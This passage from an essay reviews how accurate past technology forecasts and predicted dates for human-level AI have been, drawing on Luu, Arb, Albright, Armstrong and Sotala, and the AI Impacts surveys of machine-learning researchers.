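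Luu also thought Karnofsky had been too kind to the science fiction writers, partly because Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages. Counting every ambiguous case as a miss, which is harsher than Luu's own rule, lowers Asimov from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. All three still score far above the futurists Luu assessed, as he acknowledges.

His other complaint was that Arb gave full marks to statements that could hardly have been wrong, and some of his examples are convincing. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a passage that only asks whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to enjoy, without forecasting that they would. It gave the same mark to a remark that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster human creativity, which would have been true whatever happened.

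Luu is less persuasive about a prediction that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent and harder to bear by 2019. He declined to score it because it only extends a trend. But trends can stop, so this was a real forecast. Its result was mixed, because the air in many rich countries became much cleaner after the 1980s while the effects of greenhouse gases grew worse. "Ambiguous" would have been fairer than Arb's full marks or Luu's refusal to score it.

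Arb made a clearer mistake in grading Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. It first marked the prediction as right, apparently because aircraft have autopilots, and agreed to change it to ambiguous after a reader objected. "Wrong" would be more accurate, because human controllers directed air traffic in 2000 and still do. Heinlein wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built".

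So Arb's percentages are probably somewhat too high. But most of the gap between 44% and 7% must come from differences in what they graded, since Arb and Luu looked at different predictions by different people. Kurzweil is the only forecaster whom both Karnofsky and Luu discuss, and they disagree about the same evidence. Stuart Armstrong, Sotala's co-author, had recruited volunteers to rate predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. For the predictions about 2009, about as many ratings were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For those about 2019, false or weakly false ratings outnumbered the rest by almost three to one. Karnofsky called this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", and too aggressive overall.

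Luu objects that these totals pool all the ratings, even though volunteers chose which predictions to rate. He instead averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions about 2019, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, and only three (3%) averaged close enough to 1 to count as true. But averages move towards the middle when raters disagree, and by the same method only 32 predictions count as false, with the remaining 70 in between. Both methods show that Kurzweil was wrong more often than right, but Luu's 3% figure exaggerates how much more often.

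Neither method measures how far off Kurzweil's dates were. He expected that in the early 2000s machines would transcribe speech for deaf people and answering machines would ask callers what they wanted. Luu correctly marks both predictions as wrong, but by about 2019 some ordinary phones did both. Luu's rule would give a score close to zero both to a forecaster who is always ten or fifteen years early and to one who predicts things that never happen.

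In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, fifteen years later, he had pushed the date back eighteen years, to 2029. Luu argues that boldness does not excuse Kurzweil's low score, because his correct predictions tended to be dull, such as that the economy would not collapse.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

A year before Kubrick's film opened, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Like the film, the book looked 33 years ahead, but Kahn and Wiener meant their list as a forecast.

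Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate all hundred forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for "just wrong", and 5 for "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the eight ratings for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

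This rule is demanding, since a forecast failed if seven experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. The experts also differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had occurred, and they disagreed most about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Still, the futurist Andy Hines later went through the same list alone and got a similar result, judging that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. He already knew Albright's result and was trying to be strict, but he had hoped for a higher figure. His earlier reviews of his own and his colleagues' forecasts had come out at about 67%.

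Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than this record justified. They wrote that for each innovation, some responsible expert considered success by 2000 very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. To check whether they meant something weaker, Muehlhauser looks at their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they considered the first hundred more likely than that, they must have given each a probability above 83%.

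Albright sorted the innovations into nine groups, including aerospace, defence, materials, health and transport. The forecasters' confidence was nearly justified in one group, computers and communication, where about 80% of the forecasts were correct. No other group did better than 50%. Three of the four best-rated items were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst were nuclear explosives for mining, cheap missile defence, and two entries for human hibernation, one for days and one for months. Hibernation also features in Kubrick and Clarke's film.

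Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967 and continued to do so. The economist John Kay (1998) drew a warning from the same contrast in *The future is not what it used to be*, which looked at the futurology of the 1960s. He thought people had exaggerated how fast everything else was changing because they were misled by one extraordinary sector, electronics.

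Albright advises looking for sustained trends, but forecasters in 1967 could also see sustained trends outside electronics. In *Future Shock* (1970) the writer Alvin Toffler, another of Luu's futurists, pointed out that people had travelled at 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit soon afterwards. He invited readers to imagine how the curve would continue. Airliners in 2026 fly no faster than they did when he wrote. It was much harder then than it is now to see that the trend in electronics was the one to trust.

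Forecasters can identify a reliable trend and still misjudge what people will do with the technology. Dixon correctly saw in 1998 that telephone lines were getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Falling hardware prices also don't determine when someone will work out how to program a particular skill. HAL was a computer, and Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were best in that field, but machines reached most of his abilities about twenty years late.

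### Experts who thought a technology was remote or impossible

Arb and Albright both collected mainly predictions that something would happen. Finding forecasts that dated a technology too late requires looking for people who said that something would not happen, or not for a long time. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser says that educated opinion at any given time "almost always massively underestimates what will be technologically feasible". He thinks futurists are much better at judging what is possible but often expect it too soon. He calls these his impressions from reading many old predictions, and says that a systematic survey would be nice but expensive.

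The best example in *Overconfident Pessimism* is Wilbur Wright's forecast about human flight. In 1901 he told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. They flew in 1903, so his forecast was 48 years too late, although hardly anyone alive knew more about the problem. Wright said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor nine years later, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951. In the 1950s the mathematician George Polya thought nobody could ever build a machine that draws probable conclusions rather than strictly logical ones. Judea Pearl's work had made such reasoning a standard part of AI by the end of the 1980s.

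The computing industry also underestimated its own products. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the history of technology, agrees in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that most technology forecasts are far too optimistic. But he points out that mobile phones did better than some of their developers and promoters expected, and that people had underestimated computers earlier.

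Muehlhauser thinks that Wright was too close to the problem. He saw how hard flight was but saw no solution, and he mistook his ignorance for evidence that the solution was far away. Muehlhauser noticed the same habit in scientists he talked to. They agreed that the future is very hard to predict, then said confidently that some difficult technology was more than fifty years off. Someone who doesn't know when a technology will arrive should allow for it arriving soon as well as late.

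Muehlhauser's readers objected that he had chosen his cases selectively, since famous blunders are easy to find and nobody lists the experts who correctly said that something was far away. He conceded the point and withdrew his charge that the scientists were overconfident, because he didn't know how their other predictions had turned out. He also acknowledged that people sometimes judge correctly how close a breakthrough is, as with the first Moon landing, which looked a few years away five years before it happened.

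Some pessimistic forecasts were correct. According to Open Culture's *Sci-Fi Writer Robert Heinlein Imagines the Year 2000 in 1949* (2013), Heinlein's list of things people would not get "soon, if ever" included time travel, a permanent end to war, and "manlike robots with manlike reactions". None of these had arrived by 2000. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Caplan was lucky at least once, since he had bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

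Luu cautions that someone who bets this way will not foresee a great change until it is almost certain. How well such a bettor does depends on the length of the bet. In 1901, a bet against powered flight would have won over one year but lost over three.

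## Published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s

The most famous failed forecasts of human-level AI come from a few scientists who worked on it in the 1950s and 1960s. People usually quote one sentence from each and leave out its conditions. Muehlhauser read the original texts and concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were.

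### What the founders predicted

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years a computer with roughly a billion binary digits of storage could imitate a person well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Interrogators could therefore still identify the machine more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Writers often shorten this to a forecast that machines would pass the Turing test by 2000, and Armstrong and Sotala give both versions in the same paper.

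By 2000 an ordinary personal computer had the storage Turing had predicted, but nobody had written a program that could do what he expected. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled ten of thirty judges in five-minute conversations, although critics complained that the persona led judges to excuse its mistakes. In a 2025 experiment, interrogators who talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the machine for the person 73% of the time. Turing's date was therefore 14 or 25 years too early, depending on which result one accepts. He had presented it as a conjecture, and he thought conjectures were worth publishing because they "suggest useful lines of research".

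Seven years later the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made four predictions for 1967 in a talk written with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes them in full. One was that a computer would become world chess champion, which took until 1997. Another was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though mathematicians could dispute its importance.

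The third prediction was that critics would find real aesthetic value in a computer's music. In the 1990s some listeners mistook a program's imitations of Bach for his own work, though critics disagreed about their worth. The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them, but in 2026 most still don't.

Simon also said that machines would eventually handle the whole range of problems that people do, but he gave no date beyond "in a visible future". He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". They included a program that could learn to tell the letter A from O and another that designed small electric motors.

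In his most quoted prediction, from 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser reprints, Simon divides future work by comparative advantage, with people and machines each doing what they are relatively best at. He expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some problem solving and some services that depend on meeting face to face, but to be "somewhat less involved" in day-to-day work overall. Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon meant anything like human-level AI.

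The context softens the prediction less than Muehlhauser suggests. A person can have a comparative advantage in a job that someone else does better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him and spending the time on law. Simon could therefore believe both that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have jobs. He introduced the first claim with "Technologically" and the second with "Economically". His forecast of what machines could do by 1980 was wrong. He did not expect them to have taken over all the work by then, though the short quotation suggests he did.

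I. J. Good, one of Kubrick's advisers, published four forecasts in eleven years. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The guess applied only if someone built one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he dated the intelligence explosion to 1978. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby would then cost many times more, but matching the infant Newton would add only a small percentage to that. He put the cost at about 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten.

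In 1965 Good said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he estimated that it would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Good argued in 1970 that the subject deserved attention even if an early arrival was unlikely, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

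Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was more definite in a 1967 book, writing that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved".

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Date named | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
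| Turing | 1950 | Machine often passes for human in a five-minute test | About 2000 | 50 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 10 |
| Good | 1959 | Useful artificial brain | 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can | 1980 | 20 |
| Good | 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | 16 |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | 35 |
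| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | 1990s | About 25 to 30 |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 |

All eight dates were too early, even when read in context. Good's were the furthest off. His ultraintelligent machine still does not exist in December 2026, 32 years after the last date he gave for it. But the eight forecasts come from only five people, several of whom knew each other's views. In 1961, Minsky said he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his opinion.

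### The quotation in *Life*

Accounts of early AI hype often include a much bolder prediction attributed to Minsky. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach's article about a robot in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that it would educate itself to genius level within months. Armstrong and Sotala cite this article as their example of a claim that AI will arrive soon.

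According to histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied the statement and wrote a long rebuttal. He later told Stork that the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, but that the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

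Other mistakes in the article support this account. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but the historian Daniel Crevier says it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Darrach was clearly unreliable, but that doesn't establish what Minsky believed in 1970. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his fellow AI pioneer John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so is from 1981, after a decade of disappointments, and Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy of the rebuttal. The best evidence is the forecast Minsky published in 1967, which was a generation rather than three to eight years. That forecast was too early, whether or not he said what *Life*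 printed.

### Why chess seemed so important

The chess forecast mattered to the founders because they thought chess could reveal how intelligence works in general. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall that early researchers believed a few great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour. The researchers thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. On that view, whoever built a champion chess program would have understood most of what intelligence is. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that people might have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and that many brilliant people play chess badly.

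Simon and Newell's date for chess was thirty years too early, but the larger mistake was expecting other abilities to follow soon after. Deep Blue's search through chess positions contributed little to getting computers to converse or see.

The mistake was easier to make then than it looks now. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon and IBM's Nathaniel Rochester proposed that ten people spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these.

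Armstrong and colleagues judge that this estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available. The people who made it had worked on the theory or construction of real computers, and were used to solving complicated problems by starting with simple models. Computers already did calculations that had previously required highly skilled people, and nobody had shown that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. Researchers later learned that the things people do without effort, such as seeing and moving around, are often the hardest to program, which is now called Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

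Even in 1955 there was some reason for doubt. Rochester had designed the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected such machines to be intelligent had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues think this assumption was not obviously right or wrong.

Early programs also gave a misleading impression of how well their methods would work on harder problems. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of a program that searches for a proof by trying every combination of five axioms. For a five-line proof, it has to check at most 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. For a fifty-line proof, it has to check up to 5⁵⁰, or about 9 followed by 34 zeros, which is more than any computer could check. A researcher who had seen the program find short proofs might think that long ones needed only a somewhat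 faster computer.

### The cautious forecasters

Other scientists of the same period gave later dates or none. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, writing about partnerships between people and computers, cited a study group for the US Air Force, which had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

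McCarthy gave a similar range in 1977, when he said human-level AI would take "five to 500 years" and would need conceptual breakthroughs. He specified "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. His range, 1982 to 2477, almost certainly contains the right date, but it doesn't show which part of those five centuries is most likely. McCarthy may have become cautious only after being disappointed. Moravec wrote that when McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, the goal was to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

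Shannon was cautious in the early 1960s. In his 1963 article he called most prophecies about technology too conservative, but he also wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new sort of computer, in which no single component does an easily described job. Today's neural networks fit that description well. He did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within ten or twenty years, and he was right.

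Shannon spoke on a 1961 panel where McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs. Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a 2015 smartphone, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He said he was not an expert on computers, and he remained unconvinced.

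The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the fiercest critic. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI research to alchemy and described a repeating pattern of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. He stressed that people rely heavily on context and on unconscious processes that the programs of the day could not imitate. Muehlhauser agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that most of his criticisms were correct. Armstrong and colleagues find this awkward, because by any reasonable test of expertise the Dartmouth scientists should have been the better forecasters. They are too generous in crediting Dreyfus with correctly saying that decent chess computers were a long way off, since a chess program beat him in 1967.

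Scepticism did not guarantee good judgement either. Muehlhauser also read a 1961 book by the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued that a theorem in mathematical logic rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser gave up after four chapters because he found the arguments so weak.

Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no forecast. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. If so, the famous quotations from Simon, Good and Minsky make the field as a whole look more optimistic than it was.

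### Ninety-five predictions

A larger collection of predictions should depend less on a few famous names. For Armstrong and Sotala's study, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. For a range, he took the middle, rounded down. If someone gave a year a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's answer. Vaguer phrases required judgement. A 1970 prediction that AI would come "within thirty years" would become 1985 if he read the phrase as a range and 2000 if he read it as a deadline.

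The resulting dates vary widely. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated that the dates up to 2100 have a standard deviation of 26 years, meaning they typically fall about that far from their average. Many of the predictions must therefore be wrong by decades, whenever human-level AI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result is that over a third of predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). They took the similarity as a sign that experts know no more than anyone else. A spreadsheet error that Grace discovered makes that comparison worthless. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* notes that the public version of the data does not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala replied to Grace that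 he had coded the data in one way and that a communication error led to its being misunderstood. He added that she could find the mistake only because they had published the data.

The error affects who counted as an expert, not the predicted dates, so the combined figure of 34 predictions out of 95, or 36%, should still hold. If people had spread their predictions evenly over the following fifty years, 20% would have fallen in any given ten-year stretch, so there is a real cluster around twenty years ahead. But almost two thirds of the predictions lie outside it, and most collections of guesses have a peak somewhere. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster among supposed experts weak evidence of a preference for such dates.

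The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 were clustered in much the same way, but the sample is small and censoring distorts the comparison.

### The Maes-Garreau law

One explanation for such dates is that people hope to see the event themselves. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, by the magazine editor Kevin Kelly in The Technium, traces the idea to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, Maes compared the year each person had predicted this would be possible with the year that person would turn seventy, and reportedly found that the years matched in every case. She did not write up the talk or keep the data.

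Kelly named the law in 2007 after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed similar hopes about other technologies. He gathered all the predictions he could find of the singularity, by which he meant the arrival of superhuman AI and the changes that would follow. Half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming he lived to 100. Kelly thought this supported the law, although the other half fell after the forecaster would have turned 100.

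Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 (22%) named a date within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. That is close to chance, since about 17% would fall in that ten-year window if the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a re-analysis of the same collection, found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years to AI. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, older forecasters would give much shorter waits and the correlation would be strongly negative.

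These tests count against the claim that people expect AI just before they die. Kelly's formal version is looser, since it says only that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. A thirty-year-old can fit this version by expecting AI in twenty years, without wishing to cheat death. Kelly suggests a milder reason for such dates, that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone. Turing is a counterexample to both versions because he was 38 when he named a date fifty years away.

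### Whose predictions these are

The collection is less varied than its size suggests. AI Impacts reduced the 95 predictions to 65. It removed the combined results of large surveys, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI or were collected in a biased way. It also added a few missing predictions. The median predicted year was still 2030 under Armstrong's method of interpreting the predictions.

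Muehlhauser sorted these 65 by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who discussed superhuman AI on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for about 70% of the collection. The institute that commissioned it had close ties to the same futurists, and its contractors may have collected the predictions that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser thinks that people from the machine-learning community might have collected quite different predictions.

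AI Impacts also grouped the forecasters by occupation, separating people who worked on general AI from other AI researchers. It recorded the date by which each forecaster said or implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to have arrived, and the median dates differ greatly between groups.

| Group | Median date, predictions before 2000 | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
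| AGI researchers | None in the collection | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 1988 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 2031 | 2030 |
| Others | 2036 | 2101 |
| All | 2024 | 2042 |

Since 2000, people trying to build general AI have expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers. The most likely reason is that people who think a goal is within reach are more willing to spend a career on it. Because of this gap, the overall median depends heavily on how many people from each group are in the collection. Some of the groups are also tiny, with seven AI researchers and eight futurists before 2000, and six futurists afterwards.

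People who volunteer a date in public may differ from those who answer when asked. AI Impacts compared the collection of public statements with seven sets of survey answers from similar kinds of people. The survey median was later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in one. In the other three it fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts concludes that surveys give dates on the order of a decade later, though it calls the comparison a ballpark estimate. The true gap may be larger, because someone who is asked about 2060 and says AI will exist by then may expect it much sooner.

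### Always twenty years away

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that people in the 1940s often expected intelligent machines in about twenty years, and that the date had since been "receding at a rate of one year per year". He called two decades a "sweet spot" for predictions of radical change. A technology that will transform the world in five or ten years is usually already in limited use, so a forecaster who predicts one that soon should be able to point to it. Twenty years is close enough to interest people but leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment if the prediction fails.

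If Bostrom is right about the dates, the predicted wait for human-level AI should have stayed about the same since the 1940s. In the AI Impacts data, the correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait is only 0.13, so the wait did not grow or shrink much. Predictions made before and after 2000 also look similar. The median date for the whole collection moved 18 years, from 2024 to 2042, and most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of each other, so the date moved later by roughly one year per year.

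However, the groups behind this average differed widely. The futurists' median date hardly moved, from 2031 before 2000 to 2030 afterwards, so the predicted event got closer as time passed. The AI researchers' median moved 63 years later, which is almost certainly more than the time between their predictions. Good's date also receded faster than Bostrom's rule implies, from 1979 to 1994 in the eleven years between his first and last forecasts. With so few people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but they give little support to the idea that everyone postpones the date by a year each year.

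The word "always" is harder still to defend, because the collection contains only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. Most experts in those years did not publish dates for human-level AI. Many had learned from the failure of earlier forecasts, and the AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs. In 1984, near the height of that boom, senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues what might happen if expectations rose too high.

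The earliest predictions were also more optimistic than the rest. All six from before 1980 fell below the collection's median wait of thirty years. AI Impacts puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%, the same as six coin tosses all landing heads. The true probability is higher because the founders' opinions, unlike coin tosses, were not independent. Still, AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* treats these few forecasts as the exception in a record that otherwise changed little.

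A predicted date can keep receding even if forecasters are unbiased. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable expectations look the same however much time has passed. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each year there is a 3% chance of the breakthrough that leads to human-level AI. The chance of still waiting after *n* years is 0.97^*n*, which falls to one half after about 23 years. As long as the breakthrough hasn't happened and the forecaster still believes in the 3%, the median date will always be about 23 years away. Under this assumption, there was about a 15% chance that AI would fail to arrive between 1950 and 2012, so the long wait alone would not have shown that the estimate was unreasonable. But a forecaster who kept the same estimate throughout those years would have learned nothing about AI from the research done during them.

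Sixteen years before his remark, Bostrom (1998) set out a case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, which ends in 2033. That date has not yet passed. Since he made the remark, some forecasters' dates have moved closer instead of receding. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, for example, moved about 43 years closer between 2018 and late 2022.

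## What surveys of AI researchers have expected

A survey asks everyone the same question, including people who would never have published a date for human-level AI and who tend to expect it later than those who do publish one. But many respondents have hardly thought about the question before, so its wording can change their answers a lot.

### The 1972 poll

The earliest known survey about human-level AI, conducted in 1972, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Michie (1973) published the results in *Nature* under the title *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Of the respondents, 27% expected a computer as intelligent as an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected one in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

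These answers are much more cautious than the famous predictions. Simon allowed 20 years in 1960, and Good allowed 24 in 1970. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the 1972 answers had not been proven wrong 43 years later.

More of these forecasts have failed since. The 50-year limit passed in 2022, so unless human-level AI had arrived by then, 59% of the answers were too early, and so was the median. If the answers between 20 and 50 years were evenly spread, the median date was about 2014. By a lenient standard that counts the AI of 2026 as human-level, the median was about 12 years too early and Simon's date of 1980 was 46 years too early. By stricter standards, both errors are still growing.

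The poll is weaker evidence of the mood in the field's first years, because by 1972 the respondents had already seen Simon and Newell's predictions for 1967 fail. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie explained little about the poll's method and that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. Michie wrote that an objective basis for such forecasts was "lacking at present", which left only samples of opinion.

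### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI from the next three decades. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years.

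AI Impacts has run the longest series of these surveys. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) explains that respondents should ignore work for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They should assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, and judge when such machines could exist, even if nobody uses them.

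Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. They do the same for a second question, about occupations instead of tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
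|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put the wait at 37 years, down from 45 in 2016. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the expected date became 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey's larger sample does not explain the change, since researchers from the added venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

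AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 respondents. The headline of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

AI Impacts also asked about something close to superintelligence in Good's sense, namely how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within a certain time after high-level machine intelligence. In 2023 the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. If machines could do every task by 2047, the typical respondent would expect superintelligence by 2077 but would be surprised to see it by 2049. These medians have barely changed since 2016, when the thirty-year figure was 50%, although forecasts of when machines would catch up with people changed a lot in 2023.

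### Tasks, occupations and other wording

In the table, the date for occupations is later than the date for tasks by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap is very unlikely to come from differences between the people who answered each one.

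Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Before answering the occupation question, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Having a hard case in mind may have made the whole process seem longer. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. The task question was also the only one that told people to assume science would continue undisrupted, but this seems the least likely explanation, because researchers would have to expect wars or other disasters to hold AI back for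 most of a century.

A subtler change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half gave a probability for each of several fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first format gave an even chance of machines being able to do every task by 2040, 17 years away, and the second by 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues have no evidence about which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the published date of 2047.

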